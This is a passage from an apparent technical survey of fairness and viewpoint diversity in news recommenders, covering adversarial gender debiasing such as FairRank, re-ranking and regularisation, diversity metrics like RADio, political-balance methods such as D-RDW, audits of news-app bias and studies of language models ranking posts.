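NRMS computes the user embedding without using the candidate story. Some more accurate models compute a new embedding for each candidate, giving more weight to past clicks on similar stories. A reader's football clicks count heavily when the model scores a football story and hardly at all when it scores a recipe. This creates another route for bias. If the site displays football stories mainly to men, an embedding computed for a football story can reveal that the reader is probably a man, whatever else is in the reader's history.

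Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *FairRank*, pair each displayed candidate with an article drawn at random from the whole catalogue. The same user model produces an embedding for each of the two articles, and an adversary tries to predict gender from both. A further penalty, a Kullback–Leibler divergence like the one used for calibration, makes the two gender predictions similar. Since the random article carries no trace of the site's choices, the penalty discourages the model from using clues in the displayed one:

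$$L=L_R-\lambda L_A+L_D$$

Here $L_D$ is the divergence between the two predictions, and $\lambda$ is again 0.5.

The team tested FairRank on four models and two datasets, FairNews and FairFeeds. FairNews is the dataset from FairRec. FairFeeds comes from a commercial news feed in summer 2019 and includes 32,124 men and 17,876 women among users whose gender is known. The table gives results for UNBERT, the most accurate of the four models, with gender predicted from the ten articles it ranked highest out of 100 random ones.

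| Method | FairNews: gender guessed | FairNews: AUC | FairFeeds: gender guessed | FairFeeds: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBERT | 59.0% | 0.644 | 59.9% | 0.683 |
| With plain adversary | 57.5% | 0.639 | 57.9% | 0.677 |
| With FairRec | 56.2% | 0.638 | 56.9% | 0.677 |
| With FairRank | 53.7% | 0.640 | 54.0% | 0.678 |

FairRank lowered AUC by 0.004 to 0.006 in all four models. Its 53.7% is not comparable with FairRec's 53.4%, because FairRank started from 59.0% on an easier test. FairRank removed about 60% of the amount by which UNBERT's result exceeded guessing, less than the 83% that FairRec removed from NRMS on the full catalogue.

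FairFeeds gives the more reliable evidence. If the team balanced and divided the readers as it had for FairRec, the test used about 3,575 people and has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so 54.0% is clearly above chance. FairRank reduced the information about gender in the lists but did not remove it.

The two-embedding design also works for fairness to publishers. In *ProFairRec*, Qi and colleagues learn a fair article vector from the article's text and a biased one from its publisher's identity, train on the sum, and rank with the fair vectors alone. Their adversary predicts the publisher from the text, so the model loses information about the publisher's house style as well as its popularity.

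### Regularisation, reweighting and re-ranking

Publishers can also pursue fairness without an adversary by using regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss for a chosen measure of unfairness. *Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) proposed several such measures for systems that predict ratings, and FairRec's regularised baseline applies one to predicted click scores.

Penalising a gap between groups' average scores can leave each person's ranking unchanged. If a model gives articles an average score of 0.4 for women and 0.5 for men, adding 0.1 to every article's score for women closes the gap without changing the order of any woman's list. In their survey, Vassøy and Langseth mention an early regularised recommender that had little effect on the order of each person's items. This may partly explain why regularisation did so little in FairRec's gender test.

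Reweighting changes how much each click counts in training. Suppose men and women each make 100 clicks, and 60 of the men's and 30 of the women's are on sport. If sport and gender were unrelated, each group would have 45 sport clicks. A man's sport click therefore gets a weight of 45/60, or 0.75, and a woman's gets 45/30, or 1.5. Other clicks get 55/40 for men and 55/70 for women, and sport then makes up 45% of the weighted clicks in both groups. But reweighting doesn't change the click histories, so a model can still learn that people who have read football want more football, and so recommend more of it to men.

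Re-ranking changes a model's recommendation lists without changing the model itself. It works with any recommender, and an editor can see exactly what it changed. However, to even out a difference between women and men, the system usually needs each reader's gender when it builds the page. FairRec needs gender only during training, so it can rank articles for readers who never disclosed theirs.

Boratto, Fenu and colleagues compared methods of these kinds under one protocol in *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022). They could reproduce eight of the 15 published procedures they collected. FairRec was not one of the eight. By their criteria, this means they could not get complete, working code that accepted new data with minor changes. It does not mean they ran FairRec and got different results.

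The table shows some of their results for gender on MovieLens-1M. The accuracy gap is the difference in nDCG between men and women. The score gap measures how much the distributions of predicted scores differ between the groups, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely separate).

| Method and model | nDCG before / after | Accuracy gap before / after | Score gap before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation (SLIM-U) | 0.084 / 0.084 | 0.022 / 0.028 | 0.032 / 0.115 |
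| Resampling to balance the groups (UserKNN) | 0.137 / 0.131 | 0.031 / 0.024 | 0.074 / 0.052 |
| Re-ranking (PMF) | 0.123 / 0.123 | 0.020 / 0.015 | 0.026 / 0.006 |

Re-ranking did best here and did not reduce accuracy. The regularised model became less fair on both measures, but its penalty was designed for a different goal, to balance the numbers of men and women among the similar users on whom each person's recommendations are based. On a small music dataset, resampling widened the accuracy gap for a popularity ranking from 0.085 to 0.102.

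Boratto and colleagues also tested an adversarial method, related to FairRec, that filters gender, age and occupation out of embeddings. On MovieLens it reduced the score gap for gender only slightly, from 0.048 to 0.045. Predicting film ratings is very different from predicting news clicks, so this result does not contradict FairRec, but it shows that an adversarial method can have almost no effect when other researchers test it on a measure its designers did not use.

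### Successors and replications

The closest thing to a replication of FairRec is *Semi-FairVAE*, which used the same data and was written by largely the same researchers. It reports an AUC of 0.6287 and a top-five gender score of 68.4% for NRMS, nearly the same as the 0.6289 and 68.3% in the original paper. No independent group seems to have repeated the test on news readers with known gender, although EB-NeRD has made this possible since 2024.

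Recent work has mostly moved from news to films, shopping and music. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) keeps FairRec's central idea. It trains one representation to predict the sensitive attribute, then reduces the statistical dependence between that representation and another. Statistical independence, unlike orthogonality, would rule out the counterexample above, in which $u^d$ revealed gender perfectly without incurring a penalty.

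Other research calls the task "attribute unlearning". *LEGO* (2025) points out that deleting data and retraining does not help, because gender was never an explicit field in the click data. It also notes that extending adversarial training to several attributes requires an adversary for each, and that the method adapts poorly when the list of attributes changes. A publisher that used FairRec for gender and later wanted to hide age as well would have to retrain the model.

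*Reproducibility Companion Paper* (2025) documents a method that edits the embeddings after training instead. It checks the result with two kinds of classifier, a neural network and a set of decision trees. This is useful because FairRec's gender test relies on one type of classifier, and a different one might find information that it missed. The attackers in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* would be an even harder test, because they can use the items' content and item vectors from a substitute recommender.

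*Alleviating User-Sensitive bias with Fair Generative Sequential Recommendation Model* (2025) compares its method with seven others and, like FairRec, predicts sensitive attributes from each model's output. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (2026) reports reducing gender bias while improving accuracy on MovieLens. The loss of accuracy seen with FairRec therefore does not occur with every dataset and method.

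Adversarial training remains difficult to control. Vassøy and colleagues had to leave their adversarial filter out of part of the 2026 study because it was so sensitive to its settings and to the data. They also point out that recommendations can become neutral while the embedding still reveals gender, so removing more gender information from the embedding may reduce accuracy without making the lists fairer. A publisher that trains a model like FairRec should monitor the recommended lists and stop training when they no longer reveal gender.

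### Whether hiding gender hides real interests

*Beyond Parity* argues that equal treatment is appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to the sensitive attribute, and *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (2020) warns that enforcing it when they are related may seriously damage recommendations. For FairRec, the problem is partly that a reader's interests can reveal their gender. Suppose 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women follow football, and the embedding records only whether someone does. Guessing "man" for followers and "woman" for everyone else is right for 60 men and 80 women, or 70% of readers.

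To bring that down to 50%, the embedding must mark equal numbers of women and men as followers. If it marks 40 of each, it leaves out 20 men who are followers and includes 20 women who are not, so 40 of the 200 readers are marked incorrectly. Marking any other equal number of women and men would not give fewer errors. Real embeddings represent far more than one interest, but the same problem arises for any interest that differs by gender, however well the training works.

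Wu and colleagues accept part of this point in a footnote. They say that interests unrelated to gender may end up in both embeddings, in which case discarding the bias-aware one also discards some of those interests. In their case study, NRMS had scored the woman's football stories at 0.24 and 0.20, while FairRec scored them at 0.81 and 0.75. Wu and colleagues take this as a better match to her interests. But her history gave little sign of an interest in football, so she might equally be one of the 20 women with an invented interest.

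The main reply is that the measured loss of accuracy is small. NRMS's AUC is 0.129 above random guessing and FairRec's is 0.120 above, so FairRec keeps about 93% of that advantage. Some of the lost accuracy may never have reflected readers' interests, if the site showed sport more often to men. A drop in average accuracy can also hide gains for the readers FairRec is meant to help, such as a woman who follows football but whom NRMS treats as a typical woman.

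An auditor could check that last claim by splitting women into those who read a lot about football and those who read little, splitting men the same way for fashion, and comparing each group's recommendation accuracy before and after debiasing. If FairRec corrects stereotypes, accuracy should rise for women who read a lot about football and men who read a lot about fashion. If accuracy drops for these readers too, the model is discarding information it needs to recommend news to them. The FairRec, Semi-FairVAE and FairRank papers do not report this comparison.

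In *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) asked 800 people to choose courses they liked from an adult education catalogue and then rate a personalised list. Half got lists from an ordinary model and half from a model with gender effects removed. Women, who were the majority group, rated the ordinary lists significantly higher, while men showed no preference. Half of the participants first read an explanation of gender bias, which raised acceptance of the debiased lists, but not significantly.

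The result supports the objection, at least for women choosing courses. Krause and colleagues point out that people may prefer stereotyped lists because they fit their expectations, so a higher rating does not prove that the ordinary model found their real interests. A single rating also cannot show what people would come to like after a month of different recommendations.

Several methods let each reader decide whether to remove demographic information. Some train a separate filter for each attribute, so that one person can hide gender and another age. Another, which Vassøy and colleagues used in their experiments, adds items to a person's history and removes others until a classifier can no longer predict the person's gender or the number of changes reaches a set limit. On a news site, a reader could see which articles the system had added or removed and how this changed the recommendations,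 and could then switch the filter off.

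## Measuring and widening the range of viewpoints

A recommender that hides gender can still show readers only one side of politics. An auditor can detect this only by labelling the articles by viewpoint, and each labelling method produces different errors.

### Labels by publisher, stance and frame

The easiest method is to give every article its publisher's rating. AllSides, a US company, rates outlets from left to right using public opinion and expert judgement. *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2021) applied AllSides ratings to 40,000 articles from 41 American outlets, on a scale from −2 for very liberal outlets to +2 for very conservative ones.

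An outlet's rating may not fit a particular story. *Constructing Political Coordinates* (Earl, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reuses this dataset and lists some of its articles. A report on a pause in talks with the Taliban is labelled −1, although its headline takes no side. Such errors may partly cancel out in a count of thousands of articles, but they matter in a list of ten. The method is also no use on MIND, which omits publishers, or on EB-NeRD, which has only one.

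Stance labels describe the article itself, such as whether it supports or opposes a policy. People can judge this, but only for a limited number of articles. Software, including language models, can label far more, though a language model's political skew may affect its labels. Several studies use sentiment or party mentions instead. Sentiment is a poor guide to position, because a gloomy article can get the same score whether it is about a tax rise or a tax cut. Party mentions are ambiguous and rare. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, found that 79% of the EB-NeRD articles they used mention no party, 17% mention an independent or foreign one, and the other 4% mention only Danish parties in government or opposition.

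A frame is the angle from which an article tells a story. One newspaper may treat immigration as an economic matter and another as a matter of crime or fairness. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* used a classifier with 15 frames. The classifier picked the right frame for 67% of American test articles and 53% of 300 Portuguese-language ones, and did worst on abstract or infrequent frames such as morality, fairness and quality of life. Those three make up 53% of the labels it assigned on EB-NeRD, and morality alone accounts for a third. That seems implausible for a Danish tabloid that mostly prints general news, sport, entertainment and crime, so many of these labels are probably wrong. Even a correct frame doesn't identify a political side, because left-wing and right-wing papers can both write about immigration as a question of fairness.

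### How the baseline changes the verdict

An auditor with perfect labels would still need a baseline, the mix of viewpoints to expect from a fair system. A current dispute in the United States depends largely on the choice of baseline.

The Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, has been tracking the top 20 stories in the morning editions of Apple News, Google News, MSN and Yahoo News. NewsBusters' *Election Interference?* (2026) reports that from November 2025 to early September 2026 the four apps promoted 21,096 articles from outlets with an AllSides rating. Left-leaning outlets supplied 14,348 (68%) and right-leaning outlets 1,153 (5%). The group calls this "overt bias" before the midterm elections.

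The same 5% can look very different against other baselines. The second and third expected shares below are invented.

| Baseline | Expected right-leaning share | Observed share compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for left, centre and right | 33% | About one-sixth |
| All articles that rated outlets publish | 20% | About a quarter |
| Articles from rated outlets that pass a reliability test | 6% | Nearly the same |

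The group's later work is relevant to the third baseline. NewsBusters' *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings* (2026) reports that two of the apps feature outlets rated highly by two companies that score news sources. The group sees this as further evidence of imbalance. Readers who trust the ratings could instead see it as the explanation for the imbalance, but those who think the ratings are biased would not.

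Audience size is another possible baseline. NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026) started from the 50 most-visited US news sites and concluded that the apps promoted left-leaning ones at "nearly six times the rate" of right-leaning ones. The 92 and 16 appear to count how often left- and right-leaning outlets featured among the apps' 50 most-promoted sources. Their ratio is 5.75, but a comparison of rates must account for how many of the 50 sites lean each way. If 24 leaned left and 8 leaned right, the maximum counts across four apps would be 96 and 32. The apps would then have promoted left-leaning sites at 96% of the maximum and right-leaning ones at 50%, a ratio of about two.

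The apps in the combined count also differ widely in how many right-leaning stories they carry. In a full year of stories, *60 to 1* (Moon and Morris, 2026) counted 81 right-leaning ones out of 6,849 on Apple News (1%) and 239 out of 6,317 on Google News (4%). If the September count used the same method, at least 833 of its 1,153 right-leaning articles must have come from MSN and Yahoo.

NewsBusters' *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (2026) reports that the group took its complaint to the Federal Trade Commission on 2 December. The technology site AppleInsider replied the same day, in *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026), that the group misunderstands the service and that its research methods create the skew. AppleInsider could be right if the app adapts to the account that collects the stories, because the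 tracker would then be recording one reader's page. The four companies do not seem to have replied publicly to the September count, and no independent check of it seems to be public. The count is reasonable evidence that outlets that AllSides rates as right-leaning get few of the top places in these editions, but it does not establish why, or what share they should have.

### The RADio measures and four ideas of democracy

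The media scholar Natali Helberger argues that the right mix of news depends on what a publisher thinks democracy needs, and describes four models for recommenders. A liberal recommender supports each reader's development and autonomy, and a participatory one prepares people to be active citizens. A deliberative recommender presents competing views equally and calmly, and a critical one challenges the status quo on behalf of people the news neglects.

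*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) turned these models into five measures, and *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) put all five on a scale from 0 to 1. Each measure compares the mix of articles in a reader's list with a second mix, and a score of 0 means the two are identical. The table shows the result each model calls for.

| Measure | Comparison | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
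|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | Topics in the list and in the reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, complexity | Reading difficulty in the list and in the history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | News events in two readers' lists | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Strength of emotion in the list and in the available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
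| Representation | Political viewpoints in the list and in the available articles | – | Matches the supply | Equal shares | Reverses the supply |
| Alternative voices | Minority and majority people in the list and in the available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

Whether a high score is good or bad therefore depends on the model it is judged against. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025), which applies the measures to frames, makes the same point about its own scores.

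The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ is one mix, $Q$ is the other and $M$ is the average of the two, then

$$D_{JS}=\frac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\frac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

Suppose the available articles are half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and a reader's list is 80% left and 20% right. The average mix is 65% left and 35% right, so

$$D_{JS}=\tfrac12\left(0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.65}+0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.35}\right)+\tfrac12\left(0.8\log_2\tfrac{0.8}{0.65}+0.2\log_2\tfrac{0.2}{0.35}\right)\approx0.07$$

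The unit is bits. RADio reports the square root, 0.27 here, because the square root behaves like an ordinary distance. An auditor who compares a published score with the unrooted figure would badly misjudge the gap.

RADio also weights each article by one divided by its rank. In a ten-article list with two right-leaning articles, those two carry 51% of the weight if they come first and 7% if they come last. The score is 0.01 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, even though the articles are the same.

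Short lists produce a positive score by chance. Ten articles drawn at random from an evenly balanced supply seldom split five and five, and their average score is about 0.11 even without the rank weights. On MIND, the random ranking scored 0.258 for representation and NRMS scored 0.128. The random ranking favours no party, so its score can't be evidence of political bias. It isn't clear why NRMS matches the supply more closely than the random ranking does. An auditor should report the random score beside the model's.

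The measures rely on rough labels. Vrijenhoek and colleagues identified politicians and parties by matching names to Wikidata, but had no correct labels to check the results against. For alternative voices, they counted a person as a minority voice if the software could not link them to a Wikipedia page. This rule would include a bricklayer from the majority population and exclude a well-known politician from an ethnic minority. The divergence also treats all categories as equally different, so replacing a far-left party with a moderate left one changes the score as much as replacing it with a far-right one.

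### Whether training on clicks narrows the range

The most detailed evidence that recommenders narrow political views comes from simulated readers. Liu and colleagues built theirs from a Pew Research Center survey, which sorts Americans into nine political types, from "solid liberals" (20% of the public) to "core conservatives" (15%). Each simulated reader has a table of 70 click probabilities, one for each combination of 14 topics and five political positions. As Earl and colleagues describe the method, 92% of solid liberals want abortion to be legal in most cases, so a simulated solid liberal might click on 94% of very liberal articles about abortion, with the rate falling to 80%, 65%, 21% and 10% as the articles become more conservative.

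The simulation confirmed that recommenders can get more clicks by narrowing the range of viewpoints. Readers with extreme views clicked more, and lists dominated by one political position brought the most clicks. The recommenders also learned readers' positions on the most popular topics and applied them to all other topics, which explains why they served people with mixed views poorly, as described earlier.

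Earl and colleagues measured the narrowing with entropy, which is 1 when a list is spread evenly over the five positions and 0 when every article has the same one. Their simulated readers' tastes averaged 0.92. A standard recommender, which offers people what similar readers liked, gave them lists averaging 0.50, the same as an even split between just over two positions. Some of that drop comes from the lists being short, since ten articles drawn at random according to those tastes would score only about 0.8.

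These results depend on the assumption that a reader's clicks follow the publisher's rating. A recommender that learns from such clicks will almost inevitably sort articles by politics. Real people also click because a story is important or has a good headline, and their opinions can change. The printed formula also draws the reader's highest probability from a Beta(0.92, 1) distribution, whose average is 0.48, so a typical solid liberal would be much less keen on liberal articles than the one in the example. Either the formula contains an error or the simulated readers are less partisan than their survey answers indicate.

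Observations of real people partly support this. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* reports a late 2021 study in which 102 American voters used a political news recommender and voted articles up or down. Half could also see what the system had inferred about their politics and adjust it with sliders. Over about 30 interactions each, both groups steered the system towards less politically diverse news, and the share of articles they voted up increased.

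That study also differs from an ordinary news site. Participants read only political articles, and before anyone voted, the system was trained on articles that matched each person's answers to a political questionnaire, with articles from the opposite side as examples of what to avoid. Participants therefore began in a partial filter bubble, and the study can only show that their votes narrowed it further.

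Stance audits examine what recommenders select. A 2022 audit by Alam and colleagues, cited by Earl and colleagues, found that recommenders can favour one stance on a topic, often the one most readers already hold. But Ludwig, Müller and colleagues note in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* that empirical research has challenged the idea that algorithms mainly create uniform opinion environments. The simulations show how training on clicks could narrow the news. The size of this effect on a real site probably depends on how much politics drives that site's clicks. It may be small on EB-NeRD, where four in five articles mention no party.

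IDEA could provide a better test because it includes readers' political positions and pages of randomly chosen articles. A researcher could rate the outlets, train a recommender on the clicks, and check whether its lists cover a narrower range of viewpoints than the random pages.

### Removing political information from article vectors

One remedy is to make the model rely less on an article's political vocabulary. *Reducing Cross-Topic Political Homogenization in Content-Based News Recommendation* (Shivaram, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changes the model's attention weights to give more weight to words specific to a topic, such as "deductible", and less to partisan words that occur across topics, such as "radical" (the examples are invented). Someone who likes left-wing articles about healthcare would then be less likely to receive left-wing articles about guns merely because both use the same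 partisan words.

This made recommendations more accurate for simulated readers with mixed views, so the method may not reduce accuracy for every reader. An ordinary model works worst for those readers, and the gain might be smaller for readers who consistently take one side.

Other systems work on the whole article. One rewrites partisan language in neutral terms. Another, published in 2024, splits each article's vector into a political part and a neutral part and uses only the neutral part to make recommendations, much as FairRec does with gender.

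Earl and colleagues object that a model can ignore politics and still produce one-sided lists. If left-leaning outlets publish 80% of the articles about climate change, a model that cannot tell the outlets apart will recommend about 80% left-leaning articles on that topic. Removing political information prevents the model from adding its own skew, but it does not correct a skew in the available articles.

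### Recommending what opposing readers liked

Earl and colleagues keep the political part of the vector and use it to find readers with different views. Their method, Constructed Political Coordinates, works as follows:

1. A network trained on 32,000 articles splits each article's vector into a political half and a neutral half. A classifier must be able to tell left, centre and right from the political half but not from the neutral one.
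2. The political halves of the articles a reader has opened are averaged, with more weight for those the reader liked most.
3. The system measures how far this average lies from nine "landmark" readers, one typical member of each Pew type. The nine distances are the reader's political coordinates.
4. It finds the eight readers whose coordinates have the most negative correlation with this reader's, then looks for other readers who resemble those eight.
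5. It recommends ten unread articles that this group liked.

With only three landmarks, if one reader's distances from them were 1, 2 and 3 and another's were 3, 2 and 1, the two sets of distances would have a correlation of −1. The first reader is closest to the landmark that is farthest from the second, so each would receive articles that the other liked.

The test used 1,000 simulated readers with 20 clicks each. Earl and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to compare a reader's past articles with the new ones on the same topic. It measures how far, on average, the articles must move along the scale from −2 to +2 to turn one mix into the other. If someone has read equal numbers of articles rated −2 and −1 and receives equal numbers rated 0 and +1, the distance is 2. Unlike RADio's divergence, this measure treats moderate left as closer to far left than to far right. Earl and colleagues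 consider a distance between 1.5 and 2 ideal.

| Measure | What similar readers liked | Constructed Political Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated click rate | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Distance from past reading on the topic (0 to 4) | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Spread over the five positions (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average lean in either direction (0 to 2) | 1.20 | 0.30 |

The lists became much more balanced, but readers clicked on about a third fewer articles. The click rate fell most for readers with firm views, from 0.77 to 0.37 for core conservatives. Earl and colleagues did not try to keep the click rate high, since they wanted to show readers articles they would usually skip.

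Choosing opposing readers by their coordinates, rather than by comparing their clicks directly, gave core conservatives a wider range of positions on technology. Their past articles on the topic averaged +0.33. The simpler version, which compared clicks, recommended 107 technology articles, all rated −2. The full method recommended 46, with an average of −0.91 and a mix of moderate and strong positions.

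The results table would be more convincing if it included a random ranking. The supply of articles was balanced over the five positions, so ten random articles would score about 0.87 for spread, better than the method's 0.70. Random choice might not lose more clicks either. The solid liberal in the earlier example would click on 54% of randomly chosen abortion articles, while solid liberals clicked on 40% of the articles that the method recommended. One reader's figures for one topic aren't conclusive, but a publisher should compare the method with random choice before building it.

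The method would also be harder to run on a real log. The simulation measures enjoyment by the probability that a reader clicks on an article, but a newspaper has only the clicks themselves. The political labels are based on an article's publisher, so a site that carries only its own articles would need stance labels instead. The system can compare two readers who have no articles in common, which is an advantage for news.

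### Random walks with a target mix

D-RDW, a system by Li and colleagues, lets editors set the mix of viewpoints directly. It begins with a network that links readers to the articles they clicked. A random walk starts at a reader, moves to an article they clicked, then to another reader who clicked it, and then to another article that the second reader clicked. An article gets a high score, $c_i$, if walks reach it often. The system links a new article with no clicks to the readers of the three articles most similar to it.

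The system then chooses 20 articles that have the highest total score while meeting the editors' targets. With $x_i=1$ for a chosen article and 0 otherwise, and $G$ as the set of articles that mention only government parties, the problem is

$$\max\sum_i c_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i x_i=20,\qquad \sum_{i\in G}x_i=3$$

with a similar condition for every other target. In the experiment, Li and colleagues asked for 15% of the list to mention the government side, 15% the opposition, 15% both and 15% independent or foreign parties, with no party in the other 40%. They also set four targets for sentiment. If no set of 20 meets all the conditions, the system looks for a smaller one and fills the remaining places at random.

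The test of D-RDW covered 15,339 EB-NeRD readers and about 4,400 candidate articles. The Gini index in the table is calculated across the five party categories, and the targets have a Gini index of 0.250.

| Method | Party Gini index | Party mix compared with supply | Fragmentation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRMS | 0.880 | 0.362 | 0.632 | 0.549 |
| NRMS, re-ranked to the targets | 0.250 | 0.544 | 0.608 | Not reported |
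| Random walks with erasure | 0.842 | 0.372 | 0.443 | 0.554 |
| D-RDW | 0.250 | 0.556 | 0.394 | 0.554 |
| Random ranking | 0.873 | 0.366 | 0.705 | 0.500 |

D-RDW met the party targets exactly, but so did NRMS when Li and colleagues re-ranked its articles to the same targets. A publisher could therefore get the same balance of parties without replacing its existing model. Random walks with erasure, an older method for diversifying along the left–right spectrum, hardly changed the party mix because it uses only clicks, not article content.

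D-RDW's AUC is slightly higher than NRMS's, but it is calculated from the random walk's scores, before the system applies the targets, so it doesn't show whether balancing the lists makes the recommendations less accurate. Nobody has measured whether readers would click on the final lists. The AUCs are also low, all below the 0.597 of the popularity ranking described earlier, though that figure comes from a different sample.

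Only 0.41% of the articles mention both government and opposition parties, which would be about 18 of the 4,400. The targets require three of them in every reader's list, which is 37 times their share of the supply. This probably helps explain D-RDW's low fragmentation score, which indicates that its lists overlap a lot between readers. The overlap would suit a participatory recommender, but a publisher should check that the 18 articles deserve the attention and don't all come from the same week.

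High divergence from the supply is also a poor measure of success for a system that aims for equal shares, since a list with only opposition articles would diverge even more. The Gini index is more useful here because it can be compared directly with the target. Editors can choose other targets, and *Informfully Recommenders* includes a ready-made participatory filter, which gives all readers articles on the same key issues, and a deliberative one, which gives parties equal exposure.

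Building D-RDW's network took less than a hundredth of the energy needed to train NRMS, and producing a list of recommendations took about a fifth of the energy NRMS used to produce one, so a newsroom could update its recommendations often.

### Re-ranking by frame

*Leveraging Media Frames* adds a second score to an ordinary recommender. One network measures how similar a candidate article is to the reader's past articles in content, and another measures how similar its frame is:

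$$s=s_{\text{content}}+\lambda\,s_{\text{frame}}$$

A negative $\lambda$ favours frames that differ from those in the reader's history. An editor can change $\lambda$ without retraining either network. The table gives results for small versions of EB-NeRD and the Brazilian dataset NPR, averaged over five training runs. The distance is RADio's calibration score, applied to frames.

| $\lambda$ | NPR: AUC | NPR: distance from past frames | EB-NeRD: AUC | EB-NeRD: distance from past frames |
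|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.668 | 0.785 | 0.563 | 0.655 |
| −0.4 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.596 | 0.669 |
| 0 | 0.781 | 0.688 | 0.614 | 0.630 |
| +1.0 | 0.731 | 0.638 | 0.605 | 0.659 |

On NPR, the method works as intended, but the strongest setting lowers AUC by 0.113. A setting of −0.4 produces about 70% of the change in frames with about a quarter of the AUC loss. The paper reports a loss on EB-NeRD of only one or two points of AUC (0.01 to 0.02). That is consistent with a setting of −0.4, but the strongest setting lowers AUC there by five points.

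On EB-NeRD, favouring familiar frames ($\lambda=+1$) unexpectedly moved lists away from readers' past frames slightly more than favouring unfamiliar ones ($\lambda=-1$) did. The two settings had similar effects, so $\lambda$ gave little control over framing. Poor frame labels for Danish could explain this. So could readers' habits, since the average EB-NeRD history already contained 11.8 of the 15 frames, compared with 3.8 on NPR. At the strongest setting, NPR readers received an average of 1.8 frames new to them, and EB-NeRD readers only 0.2.

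Recommending articles with different frames also changes the topics, because frames and topics are related. A reader who follows healthcare might get a crime story instead of a different angle on healthcare. An editor could avoid that by re-ranking only articles on the same topic. In earlier work, Mulder and colleagues (2021) labelled the problem, cause, moral judgement and proposed remedy in each article's argument, instead of one overall frame. This suits a debate on a single issue better, since two articles may agree that there is a housing shortage but disagree about how to end it.

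### Whether opposing views polarise readers

Each of these remedies assumes that people benefit from a wider range of views, but a well-known objection is that meeting the other side can harden opinions. Earl and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They also cite 2002 work by the political scientist Diana Mutz, which found that contact with conflicting views in people's own social networks increases tolerance. The settings may explain the difference, since people have a relationship with a friend who argues with them but not with a stranger who writes a hostile post. Reading a news article is not quite like either situation.

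Simulations cannot answer the objection, because simulated readers never change their minds. Studies with real people suggest that reactions vary. In an experiment by Munson and Resnick (2010), described in *How Does Empowering Users*, people were dissatisfied with lists of political articles that contradicted their views. Lists that mostly agreed with them made some people more satisfied but not others, which suggests that some people avoid opposing views and others look for them.

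The 102-person study found a similar split. Compared with people without sliders, those with sliders were more likely to move towards less extreme articles if they began with extreme ones, and somewhat more likely to move towards the extremes if they began with moderate ones. Many participants moved from one end of the spectrum to the centre, but their lists became less diverse, because a list of only centrist articles is also narrow. The sliders did make people more aware that their recommendations lacked variety. The study recorded votes and awareness, but not whether anyone became more hostile to the other side.

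The evidence is therefore too thin to rule out harm from showing readers opposing articles, but it doesn't suggest that every reader will react badly. It favours a cautious design that offers moderate opposing articles before extreme ones, keeps to the reader's topic and lets readers adjust the mix of viewpoints. Click logs can't distinguish readers who open an opposing article in anger from those who open it out of curiosity, so a publisher that tries this should survey a random sample of readers before and after about their political views and their feelings towards opponents.

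## Checking a language model that ranks news

A publisher can rank articles without training a recommender. It sends a general-purpose language model an instruction, such as "Rank these articles for this reader", along with headlines the reader has clicked and a numbered list of candidate articles. The model returns the numbers in ranked order. Among social networks, X already uses its Grok model to rank feeds, and Bluesky has an app that builds feeds with Anthropic's Claude.

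NRMS learns what to rank highly from the site's click log. A prompted model's preferences come from the text its developer first trained it on (pretraining), later training, and the wording of the prompt, so it can be biased before a site has collected any clicks. Most of the corrections described so far do not help. Propensity weighting has no training clicks to reweight, and a model that runs on another company's servers usually gives the publisher no user embedding to make neutral. Re-ranking and changing what the prompt contains still work.

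When a publisher trains a language model on clicks, the click log also shapes the model. Ishihara retrained the Nikkei headline generator on sessions chosen so that no target title appeared twice. The number of distinct titles it produced nearly doubled, to 39,479, but its exact matches fell from 2,461 to 81. The new training set was about a hundredth the size of the original, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of removing repeats and using less data.

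The headlines a language model prefers when prompted can differ from the ones readers click. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used tests in which the news site Upworthy had shown randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story. A small language model picked the more-clicked headline of a pair 53.7% of the time when only prompted, and 86.5% after training on clicks. Headlines with question marks tended to get fewer clicks in these tests, but the prompted model chose them more often.

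### Polarised posts and left-leaning authors

*Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, April 2026) tested GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each trial gave a model the text of 100 posts and asked for the top ten. The six prompts included requests for popular, informative or controversial posts, and one that said only "Rank these posts." The paper reports 540,000 simulated selections, but that figure counts the posts shown to the models, which made 54,000 picks across 5,400 lists.

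All three models selected posts that were more polarised than the pool they chose from, by an average of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt only asked for a ranking, the difference was 0.21, nearly as large as when it asked for controversial posts (0.23), so an auditor cannot treat a prompt with no stated goal as a neutral baseline.

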